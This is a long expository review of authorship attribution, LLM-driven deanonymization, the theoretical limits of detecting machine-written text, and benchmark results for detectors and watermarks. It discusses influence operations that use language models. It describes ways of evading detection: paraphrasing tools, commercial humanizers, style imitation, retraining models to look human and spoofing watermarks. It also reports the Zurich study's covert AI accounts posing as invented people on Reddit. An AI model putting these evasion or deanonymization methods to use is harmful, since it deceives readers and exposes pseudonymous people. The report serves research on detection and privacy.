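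*Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) tested a system that moves each student's writing towards the average of a group with a similar style. Three programs, one of them based on Burrows's work, then ranked the candidate authors for each text. Each text scored one divided by its real author's rank, so first place gave 1 and fourth place 0.25. The researchers divided the average score by the score expected from random guessing. Rewriting lowered this ratio most for LUAR, the most accurate of the three programs. On two of the three datasets, nearly all the rewriting methods they compared left a similar risk of identification. Most of the benefit there seems to come from having a model rewrite the text at all, rather than from the particular method.

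Language models have been less successful at impersonating specific people. Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o emails from the energy company Enron, text messages and tweets by dozens of people, and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in each person's style. Their instructions ranged from one sentence to a procedure of several steps. They then used six verification methods to test whether the person being imitated had written the result. Most of the log-likelihood ratios were negative, correctly indicating a different author. More elaborate instructions had no consistent advantage. The results were least conclusive for the emails, and one method, AdHominem, often produced scores too close to zero to support either conclusion.

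Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected texts by other people. On the emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for the imitations than for the human texts. Zeng and Nini attribute this at least partly to vocabulary. People repeat favourite words and phrases, but GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied than that of the people it imitated. LUAR may therefore have been detecting machine writing rather than identifying the author.

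GPT-4o was old by the time the results appeared. Gupta and Ishihara tested six newer, widely used models available in January 2026. They chose the 100 Amazon reviewers with the most consistent styles. For each one, they gave every model three of the person's reviews and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. Under the 0.265 threshold, 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's imitations passed as the reviewer's own work. The rate was 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and zero for the other three models.

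Gemini mostly succeeded by copying. Its reviews contained roughly 700 sentences identical to ones in the samples under each of two sets of instructions, one of which forbade copying. A comparison of each reviewer's own texts with one another found only 58 identical sentences. An analyst who checked for repeated sentences as well as style would catch many of these imitations, but a verification program that uses only the style score would wrongly attribute about a third of Gemini's reviews to a real person.

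Hiding an author's style is easier than imitating another's, because any style that is different enough will hide the author, while an imitation has to come close to one particular person's style. A model can therefore hide one author well and still imitate another badly. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) found that extra information about the user improved imitation but generally made hiding less effective.

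The distances in the Amazon test show how much impersonating someone differs from avoiding recognition. GPT-5.2's imitations were on average 0.449 from their targets, so they were less similar to the target's reviews than a random stranger's usually were. A reviewer who asked GPT-5.2 to write in the reviewer's own style would probably fail to pass as themselves, which would suit anyone who wanted to avoid recognition. Neither Zeng and Nini nor Gupta and Ishihara tested hiding directly, since they measured only how close the text came to the person the model was imitating. Zeng and Nini did not check whether the person who wrote the source text was still recognisable.

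More skilled attackers may also do better at impersonation. Zeng and Nini tested only what a beginner could do with written instructions, and did not retrain the model or let it learn from a verification program's answers. Alperin and colleagues used more strategic attacks and reached a success rate of up to 78%. The finding that impersonation does not evade verification therefore applies to simple prompting of the models tested, and may not hold for a determined operator with newer models.

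Influence operations usually only need to hide who wrote their text. Megan's operators don't need her to sound like a particular nurse, as long as her posts don't match Anna's articles. When an operation does copy a real person, as in the case Anthropic linked to the MEK, it has to convince that person's contacts, who probably won't run a verification program. Zeng and Nini cite studies in which human readers often failed to notice a model's imitations.

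### Linking accounts by what they say

A faithful rewrite changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. Suppose a nurse in Ohio, posting under a pseudonym, says she moved there from Leeds in 2019, works nights on a children's ward and breeds greyhounds. A language model can replace all her favourite phrases, but a faithful rewrite will still mention the move, the ward and the greyhounds. Three independent facts that each fit one person in a thousand would together fit one in a billion. To remove this evidence, the nurse would have to omit or change facts that may be her reason for posting.

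Stylometry normally treats the subject of a text as a distraction, which is why researchers mask nouns and verbs. But content can help identify an author, even in fiction. When Stropkay and colleagues kept only the content words in the novels they studied, their models learned to recognise six of the eight authors, compared with five when they kept only the function words.

Language models now make it cheap to search for people by content. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, for one to four dollars per profile. It also apparently identified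 nine of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. The researchers had to judge those matches by hand, so the figure is uncertain.

The method for larger groups has four steps. A language model first summarizes the facts and interests in each account's posts. A search program then finds the accounts with the most similar summaries, and a language model compares the best candidates in detail. The last step gives each match a confidence level, so the system can withhold an answer when the evidence is weak.

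The researchers used this system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the answers were right, the system found the matching account for 45.1% of the profiles. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. The search step alone found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from the detailed comparison.

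The more people reveal, the more of them the system can identify. In a test on Reddit, the researchers tried to match users' posts in a large film forum with the same users' posts in smaller ones, using only the films they discussed. With 90% of its matches correct, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In another test, the researchers split users' Reddit histories in two, with a one-year gap between the halves. The system reconnected about a third of the histories, with 99% of its matches correct.

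These tests probably make the task look easier than it is. People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying hard to hide, and two halves of one account are more alike than a person's public and secret accounts. The users in these tests also always had a match to find. In a real search many would have none, and Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this case. Let *p* be the share of users who have a match, *t* the share of those whom the system matches correctly, *m* the share whom it matches to the wrong person, and *f* the share of users without a match for whom it names someone anyway. The share of correct answers is then

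*pt* / (*pt* + *pm* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The researchers estimate that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of the system could find about 9% of those users with 90% of its answers right. This estimate is uncertain because they tested only about 5,000 users without a match, too few to show that the system wrongly names someone rarely enough. If it did so for just one in 5,000 such users, only about 4% of its answers would be right.

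The method is a greater danger to honest people who use pseudonyms than to a careful influence operation. It can identify the real nurse because the facts she gives are true, but it can't trace Megan to a real person because the firm made up her school and her life in Ohio. Lermen and colleagues tested only real people's accounts. An operator who writes from experience could still reveal identifying details, and reusing one biography for several personas would make them easier to connect. A language model can write forty different biographies in a few minutes, but all forty accounts still have to complain about electricity prices, which could help connect them.

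## Why closer imitation makes a single text harder to classify

Stylometry compares a disputed text with what particular people have written. A program that checks whether a machine wrote one of Megan Doyle's posts has to compare it with two much larger collections: every post a person might write, and every post a language model might produce. In 2023, two groups at the University of Maryland studied the limits of this comparison. One considered a single text at a time and concluded that reliable detection gets harder as models imitate people better. The other concluded that detection is nearly always possible, which is compatible with the first result because this group considered many texts from the same source.

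### Total variation distance

Suppose that everyone who replies to a comment writes a single word, either "thanks" or "cheers". People write "thanks" 60% of the time, and a language model writes it 90% of the time. These percentages give two probability distributions, *h* for human text and *m* for machine text. The total variation distance, or TV, is a number from 0 to 1 for how far apart they are. To calculate it, take the difference in probability for each possible text *x*, add up the differences and halve the result:

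TV = ½ Σ |*m*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)|.

Here the difference is 0.3 for both "thanks" and "cheers", so TV is 0.3. A TV of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and a TV of 1 means no text could come from both sources. The same formula applies to real posts, but the sum runs over every possible post, which is far too many to list.

The best detector for these replies flags "thanks". It catches 90% of the machine's replies and wrongly flags 60% of people's. The gap between the two rates is 0.3, the same as TV, and this is no coincidence. Whichever texts a detector flags, the share of machine texts it catches (*t*) minus its false positive rate (*f*) equals the sum of *m*(*x*) − *h*(*x*) over those texts. That sum is largest when the detector flags exactly the texts that the machine is more likely to write, and its value is then TV. Every detector therefore obeys

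*t* ≤ *f* + TV.

A better detector can get closer to this limit by estimating more accurately which texts the machine is more likely to produce, but can't pass it. Even a detector that knew both distributions perfectly would make mistakes wherever they overlap. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that if half of the texts come from machines, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). For the one-word replies, this rate is 35%.

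### A ceiling for one text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, which a journal published in 2025, used this limit to cap the AUROC of any detector:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

The AUROC is the area under the curve of *t* against *f*. Since *t* can't exceed *f* + TV, the highest possible curve starts at TV and rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, where *f* is 1 − TV. The area above it is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which multiplies out to the formula above.

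If TV is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If TV is 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, little better than guessing. The limits are stricter for a platform that must keep false positives rare. With a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 51% of machine texts when TV is 0.5 and 11% when it is 0.1. On the platform with 1,000 operation accounts among 1,000,000, a detector that read one post per account could flag at most 110 of the operation's accounts when TV is 0.1, along with 9,990 innocent ones. To catch 90% of machine texts at that false positive rate, TV must be at least 0.89.

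Even the best detector may not reach the AUROC ceiling. For the one-word replies, the ceiling is 0.755, but the best detector's AUROC is only 0.65 because a single word gives it just two possible scores. The best detector's AUROC is always at least (1 + TV)/2, so when TV is 0.1, it lies between 0.55 and 0.595.

### More texts from the same source

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replied that investigators often have more than one text. A Twitter account, for example, may have hundreds of posts. If one source wrote them all, the small differences between human and machine text add up.

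The one-word replies show how. Out of 100 replies, a person will write "thanks" about 60 times and the machine about 90 times, so a detector that flags accounts with more than 75 will rarely be wrong. The proof uses the same idea for any two distributions. Let *δ* be the TV for a single text. The detector counts how many of an account's *n* posts are of the kinds the machine favours, and flags the account if the share is above the midpoint between the human and machine averages. If the posts are independent, the chance of a false positive is at most e^(−*nδ*²/2), and so is the chance of a miss. The TV between whole collections of *n* posts is therefore at least

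1 − 2e^(−*nδ*²/2),

which approaches 1 as *n* grows, however small *δ* is.

From this, Chakraborty and colleagues derive the number of posts needed for an AUROC of *a*:

*n* = (1/*δ*²) ln(2/(1 − *a*)).

For a TV of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.9, this gives 100 × ln 20, or about 300 posts. But the derivation assumes that the best detector always reaches the ceiling of Sadasivan and colleagues, and the one-word replies show that it may not. Using the guaranteed minimum of (1 + TV)/2 instead gives

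*n* = (2/*δ*²) ln(1/(1 − *a*)),

which is 461 posts.

| TV for one text | Highest possible AUROC for one text | Most machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate | Independent posts that guarantee an AUROC of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% | 116 |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 461 |
| 0.05 | 0.549 | 6% | 1,843 |

Each time TV halves, the number of posts in the last column roughly quadruples. An AUROC of 0.9 is also a modest target. The detector in the earlier platform example caught 95% of operation accounts with a false positive rate of 1%. By the same reasoning, guaranteeing that performance at a TV of 0.1 takes about 750 posts.

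These numbers are enough for any pair of distributions, but many pairs need far fewer. Chakraborty and colleagues state their theorem as a minimum, but their proof shows only that this many posts are enough. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) states that the number needed for a fixed error rate depends on another measure of distance, the Hellinger divergence. As TV shrinks, that number can grow as slowly as 1/TV or as fast as 1/TV². Suppose a model uses a certain phrase in 10% of its posts and people never use it. TV is 0.1, and 16 posts are enough for an AUROC of 0.9, because a single occurrence shows that the model wrote them. If the model instead uses the phrase in 55% of its posts and people use it in 45% of theirs, TV is still 0.1, but the detector needs about 80 posts.

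### Posts that aren't independent

An account that publishes the same message 300 times provides only one piece of evidence. Megan's posts are less repetitive, but they share a persona, a topic and probably a set of instructions to the model. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases with a number *ρ*, which runs from 0 to 1 and describes how strongly each post follows the average of the earlier ones. If TV is 0.1 and all of an account's posts depend on one another in this way, the theorem no longer guarantees detection once *ρ* reaches about 0.05, however many posts there are, though detection may still be possible.

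Real people's posts aren't independent samples of human writing either, because each person has habits of style. Take the phrase that people use in 45% of their posts on average and the model uses in 55%. A real nurse who uses it in 60% of hers will look more like a machine the more she posts, so extra evidence makes the detector more confident in a wrong answer. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human prose, because a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce very different text. A model also has many distributions, one for each prompt and setting. A general-purpose detector has to work for every likely pair of human and model distributions, including the most similar ones.

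Statisticians can design tests that tolerate some error in the assumed distributions, but these tests can be fragile. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that for some pairs of distributions, such a test fails if the real error is only slightly larger than the test allows for. As samples accumulate, the sum of its false positive rate and miss rate approaches 1, which is no better than guessing.

Many accounts, such as Secondary Infektion's single-use ones, also have too few posts. An investigator could pool posts from several accounts. If Megan and the forty other accounts had each posted 12 times, they would have 492 posts together, more than the 461 in the table. But the investigator would first have to know that the accounts belong together, which takes evidence from outside the individual texts, such as their timing or shared links. If half of the pooled posts came from real people whose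 accounts were included by mistake, or if the operators wrote half of the posts themselves, TV would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 and the guarantee would require 1,843 posts.

### Capability and closeness to human text

Neither theorem gives the size of TV for any actual model. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models can get closer to human text, but acknowledge this is hard to check because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts. They offer two experiments in support. In the first, they trained small neural networks to imitate artificial three-word sequences drawn from a known distribution, and the larger networks came closer. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with the kind of web text it was trained on. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and recorded only which group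 each word fragment belonged to. The estimated TV fell as the model got larger.

The second experiment is weak evidence about real prose, because grouping words can hide differences between them. If "thanks" and "cheers" were in the same group, the TV for the one-word replies would drop from 0.3 to zero. Both experiments also used models trained only to imitate a body of text.

Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, further argues that perfect detection is mathematically impossible. This is probably true, since perfect detection requires a TV of exactly 1, but a detector can be very useful without being perfect. Ganie also argues that training pushes the machine's distribution towards the human one until detectors can only guess. That describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of mostly human text. The resulting base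 model continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers, often using people's ratings of its replies. This later training favors answers that people like, whether or not people usually write that way.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words from each of thousands of human texts, including news, fiction and podcast transcripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared the results with what the human author wrote next. The base versions of Meta's Llama 3 used most grammatical features at close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions and GPT-4o did not. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as humans did, and the word "tapestry" 155 times as often. Larger models were generally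 no closer to human style than smaller ones, although they did better on other tests.

Results like these can show that TV is large, because if a detector catches a share *t* of machine texts with a false positive rate *f*, TV must be at least *t* − *f*. Reinhart and colleagues trained programs to tell human texts from those of one model by 66 features of grammar and style, and the programs were typically 93% to 98% accurate. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, 93% accuracy means a TV of at least 0.86 for passages of that kind.

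A detector can fail on machine text that still differs from human writing if it hasn't been trained on suitable examples. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) found that base models' continuations of human-written text tend to pass as human. Yet *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained a detector partly on base-model text and reached 97.33% accuracy on such text in a small test, compared with 100% on text from some versions of the model with further training.

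Other studies mostly agree that the later training makes text easier to detect. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave base and fully trained models the same human-written openings. The base models' continuations were closer to human text, and the more accurate detectors flagged them far less often. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, trained an early Llama model on human preferences and found that its answers became better and easier to detect. The answers also became longer, so they may have been easier to detect partly because the detector had more text.

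Comparisons between generations of models are harder to interpret. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026), models wrote opening paragraphs for New York Times headlines. The newer, instruction-tuned models used a narrower range of grammatical constructions than base models from 2023, and both used a narrower range than the newspaper's journalists. But the two generations also received different prompts, which may explain some of the gap. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), an old OpenAI base model matched human style very well, but a newer one, Llama 3.1, matched it best. Models may therefore get better at imitation in the first stage of training and lose some of that ability in the second.

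An operator can try to change a model's default style by prompting or retraining it. Prompting wasn't enough for the models that Reinhart and colleagues tested, since their prompts already told each model to match the sample. Retraining may work better. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* found that further training on text in the style of a base model made a model look human to detectors again, even though nobody had trained it to evade them. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, which is free to download and run.

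If developers or operators bring a model's text closer to human writing, the ceiling for classifying a single text falls, and better detectors cannot raise it. The theorem does not show that this has already happened. For the instruction-tuned models of 2024, a TV of at least 0.86 puts the ceiling at 0.99 or higher, so detectors that scored lower on similar passages still had room to improve.

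## How well detectors of machine-written text work now

Nobody can calculate how likely people and models are to write every possible post, so detectors measure something simpler, such as how predictable the words are or how closely a text resembles known machine writing. The best detectors now make very few mistakes on text that current models write in response to a plain request. They miss more when the model imitates a particular style, and in one experiment they missed almost everything from models retrained on a single author's books. Knowing whether a machine wrote a text also doesn't show whether the text is deceptive.

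### Measuring predictability

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one, usually one that is fairly likely. People make unlikely choices more often. A detector can use this difference by averaging the logarithm of the probability that a reference model gives each token in a text. If the average is above a threshold, the detector flags the text. Researchers often convert the average into perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable.

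This was the most common method that needed no training examples when *DetectGPT* (2023) appeared. Its drawback is that people also write predictable prose, especially about routine subjects. DetectGPT therefore compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself, in three steps that *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) calls perturb, score and compare. One model replaces a few words to make the copies. A reference model then calculates the probability of the original and of each copy, and the detector takes the difference:

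*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − (1/*k*) Σ log *p*(*x̃ᵢ*),

where *x* is the original, *x̃₁* to *x̃ₖ* are the *k* copies and *p* is the reference model's probability.

Suppose one of Megan Doyle's posts has a log probability of −60, and four altered copies have −66, −63, −67 and −64. The copies average −65, so *d* is 5. A real nurse's post has a log probability of −90, and its copies have −92, −89, −91 and −88. These also average −90, so *d* is 0. With a threshold of 2, the detector flags only Megan's post. The method works because a model's wording tends to be close to the most probable phrasing, so almost any change makes it less probable, while a change to a person's wording can easily make it more probable.

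DetectGPT improved the AUROC for detecting machine-written news articles by more than 0.1 over the best comparable earlier method. But it scored each text with the same model that wrote it, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial chatbot.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) presents a detector that corrects for unusual prompts. If someone asks a chatbot for a limerick about a beekeeper who repairs submarines, the answer will contain unlikely words, and a detector without access to the request may classify it as human writing. Binoculars uses two models to measure how unlikely the text is under the first model, then divides that by how unlikely the second model's predictions for the same passage are under the first. A strange subject raises both numbers. Binoculars flags texts with a low ratio, which means the writer's choices were about as predictable as a model's would have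 been.

These methods have done badly on newer models, even though they need no examples of a model's writing and so should in principle work on models released after them. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, tried Binoculars at its most cautious setting on 30 articles from each model they tested. It caught 97% of the articles by GPT-4o but only 10% of those by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, tested Binoculars on scientific prose from five newer commercial models, using a threshold at which it would flag 0.1% of human passages. It also flagged 0.1% of the machine-written passages, which is no better than guessing.

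### Learning from examples

Trained classifiers learn the differences between human and machine text from large collections of both. To build theirs, Huang and colleagues took about 92,000 passages from research papers that predate ChatGPT, removed each one and had one of 15 language models write a replacement. They then trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5, to tell the originals from the replacements. Their text-based detector scores a passage in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and averages the results. To set the threshold, they ran it on about 350,000 other human passages and chose the score that only 0.1% of them exceeded.

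Pangram, a leading commercial detector, is also a trained classifier. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested it in June 2026, Pangram's developer repeatedly finds human texts that the program gets wrong and trains it again on them, a method called "hard-negative mining". GPTZero, a competitor, uses perplexity and how much it varies within a text. Other detectors combine methods. *StyleDecipher* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains a classifier on how much a text's style changes when a model rewrites it.

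A general-purpose chatbot can now detect machine-written text without special training. This worked poorly in early 2025, when Russell and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a machine had written an article. It recognised 57% of o1-pro's articles, and 7% of those o1-pro had been told to make sound human. By December 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues had found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given a single written prompt, performed about as well as the detector Pangram 4.1 (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, 2026). They also gave 72 models the same 860 documents, some of which mixed human and machine work. GPT-4o judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 94%.

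As language models improve, they may imitate people better, but they also get better at recognising machine writing, and anyone can use them to detect it. Desai and colleagues calculate that using GPT-6.1 Sol as a detector costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's text. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, an open-source method from Google DeepMind, to comply with the EU's AI Act. When several tokens would fit, the system influences which one the model picks. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026).

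In a simplified version of a watermark, a secret key and the last few tokens divide the vocabulary at random into two halves at each step, and the model chooses more often from the favoured half. A person who doesn't know the key will use favoured tokens about half the time. If 70 out of 100 tokens in a text are favoured, the text almost certainly carries the watermark, because chance would produce 70 or more only once in about 25,000 texts. Short posts provide much weaker evidence, because in a text of 20 tokens, chance would produce the same proportion, 14 or more, about once in 17 texts.

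Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the watermark may also disappear if someone heavily rewrites the text or mixes it with other writing. A detector could also mistake a person's writing for Claude's, because the mark can appear on text that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. Anthropic adds that some older models, including Claude Opus 4.6, may not mark text reliably when a user changes the settings for how randomly the model picks its words.

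The main weakness of watermarks is that they need the developer's cooperation. Megan's operators can use an open-weight model that adds no watermark, so the lack of one is no evidence that a person wrote her posts. Finding a watermark isn't conclusive either, because the University of Maryland group that derived the ceiling on the AUROC also showed that an attacker can learn enough about some watermarks to make human writing look machine-made.

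### Results on ordinary machine text

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports one of the most careful independent tests of detectors. The researchers collected 1,992 passages written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every passage. The human-written Amazon reviews averaged about 80 words, and the passages from novels about 970.

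At a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine-written ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed at most 2.9% of the machine-written ones. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. An older open-source classifier, trained on output from GPT-2, labelled 95% of the human passages as machine-written.

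Jabarian and Imas also report lower miss rates for Pangram and Originality.ai, using thresholds that they tuned for each genre on the test passages themselves. Those figures are probably too favourable, since someone checking a new text can't tune the threshold on it without already knowing whether a machine wrote it.

Plain machine text from newer models isn't noticeably harder to catch. Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro short requests such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and collected 297 passages of about 500 words. Pangram caught all of them, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. Of 495 human passages from before 2022, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction.

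The largest of these tests, by Desai and colleagues, used 36,427 documents from 24 datasets, averaging about 750 words. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), by other researchers, also found a low false positive rate. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no machine text, while an open-source detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages.

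A detector that makes no errors on 9,687 documents could still have a false positive rate of 0.03%, since at that rate a sample of that size would contain no errors about one time in 20. On a platform with a million accounts, that rate would mean about 300 false accusations each time every account was checked.

These results also apply only to the best detectors. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that other programs in the same test misclassified every human text. A teacher or moderator who uses the first free detector they find can't assume it performs like Pangram.

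### Expert readers and unsuspecting ones

Russell and colleagues also paid freelancers to judge whether non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were machine-written, as half of them were, and to explain each decision. Four readers who never used chatbots, or didn't use them for writing, did about as well as chance. They caught 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human-written ones, but were confident in their answers.

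Five readers who often used chatbots for writing did much better. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the machine text and told the model to make some of it sound human. The readers looked for words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic conclusions. With o1-pro, they paid more attention to signs of a human writer. For instance, journalists repeat "says", while the model tended to write "notes" or "explains".

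Individual readers were less reliable than the vote. One of the five caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those written to sound human. The researchers had also chosen the group carefully, recruiting four of the readers because their backgrounds were similar to that of the first, who did almost perfectly in an initial trial. The result shows that some people can detect machine-written text very well, but not that most regular chatbot users can.

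People who aren't looking for machine text may not notice it. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, disclosed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,000 comments there over several months. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers wrote in a draft of their results that users had never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments.

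Nobody had asked these users to judge who wrote the comments, and some may have been suspicious but scrolled past, so their silence doesn't show how well they could have spotted machine-written text. Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts, so it noticed something that readers apparently missed. Still, the case resembles an influence operation more closely than a test does when readers know that half the articles come from a machine.

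### Paraphrasing, short posts and other languages

In 2023, rewording a text was enough to defeat most detectors. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* introduced DIPPER, a model that rewrites whole paragraphs and lets the user choose how much to change the words and their order. At a false positive rate of 1%, DetectGPT caught 70.3% of texts before DIPPER paraphrased them and 4.6% afterward, though their meaning barely changed. The Maryland group then paraphrased texts several times in a row. This recursive paraphrasing greatly weakened several kinds of detector, including those that look for watermarks, and often reduced the quality of the text only slightly.

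The DIPPER paper proposed that AI companies store what their models write and search these records for passages similar in meaning to the text being checked. With 15 million stored texts, this method caught 80% to 97% of paraphrased passages and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones. It can't detect text from models people run on their own computers.

The better trained classifiers have since become much harder to fool this way. Pangram and GPTZero both caught all 30 paraphrased GPT-4o articles in the test by Russell and colleagues. Jabarian and Imas ran their machine-written passages through StealthGPT, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detection. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, but GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. An operator who buys such a tool may therefore escape one detector but not another, and can check which detectors the text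 escapes before posting it.

Detectors are still less reliable on short texts, and most posts on X are short. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate was highest for restaurant reviews, at 2.5%. The samples were small, but if that rate held, checking one short human-written post from each of a million accounts would wrongly flag about 25,000 people. GPTZero missed 12% of the very short Amazon reviews written by Claude Opus 4, while Pangram missed 1.5%. Originality.ai did not score some of the passages because they were too short.

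Detectors also do worse outside English. In tests for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught 71% of non-English machine text, and the open-source detector caught 36%. Pangram 4.1's documentation also lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope, according to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026). Influence operations use models to translate text, as the former Sputnik Moldova editor did with Claude.

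### Imitating a style

A few samples of someone's writing can make a model's text much harder to detect. Epoch AI showed each model five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of the results, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. They missed almost none when the same models wrote on the same topics from a short request. With the samples, the detectors missed 1% to 5% of the fiction but 24% to 29% of the scientific writing. Pangram did worst on scientific passages by Gemini, missing 48%. Some of the misses were verdicts of "mixed" authorship, which Epoch AI counted as failures.

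Huang and colleagues set a harder task by giving each model an entire research paper with one passage missing and telling it to fill the gap in the paper's style and notation. Pangram 4 caught 69% of the prose passages written by five commercial models when it was given text extracted from the finished page. Its cautious threshold explains part of the shortfall, because it caught 87% when the researchers allowed a false positive rate of 0.1%. It caught fewer of the proofs, 32% at its own threshold and 66% at the researchers' threshold.

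Huang and colleagues were finishing their work when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They generated about 100 passages of prose and 100 proofs with each model, and Pangram 4 caught at most a quarter of either kind. In this test, it caught the newer models much less often than older ones.

| Test | Models that wrote the text | Length | Share Pangram caught |
|---|---|---|---|
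| Jabarian and Imas, six genres | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash | About 80 to 1,000 words | 97–99% |
| Epoch AI, plain request | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 500 words | 100% |
| Epoch AI, imitating an author | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 500 words | 90% |
| Desai and colleagues, 24 datasets | Many models | About 750 words on average | 97% |
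| Huang and colleagues, matching a paper's prose | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | One paragraph | 69% |
| Huang and colleagues, matching a paper's prose | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | One paragraph | 21–22% |

The tests used different versions of Pangram, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, though the last two use the same version and the same kind of text. Detection may have dropped between those two partly because a classifier can't learn from models that didn't exist when its developer trained it. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding 1,150 passages from the two new models to their own detectors' training data. With a false positive rate of 0.005%, the version that reads a paper's source code then caught 79% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs, up from 40%. It barely improved on prose by Claude Opus 5.5, from 41.5% to 42%. A version that reads an image of the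 page improved more on the same prose, from 27% to 60%. Retraining can therefore help detectors partly catch up with a new model, but until then its users are more likely to escape detection.

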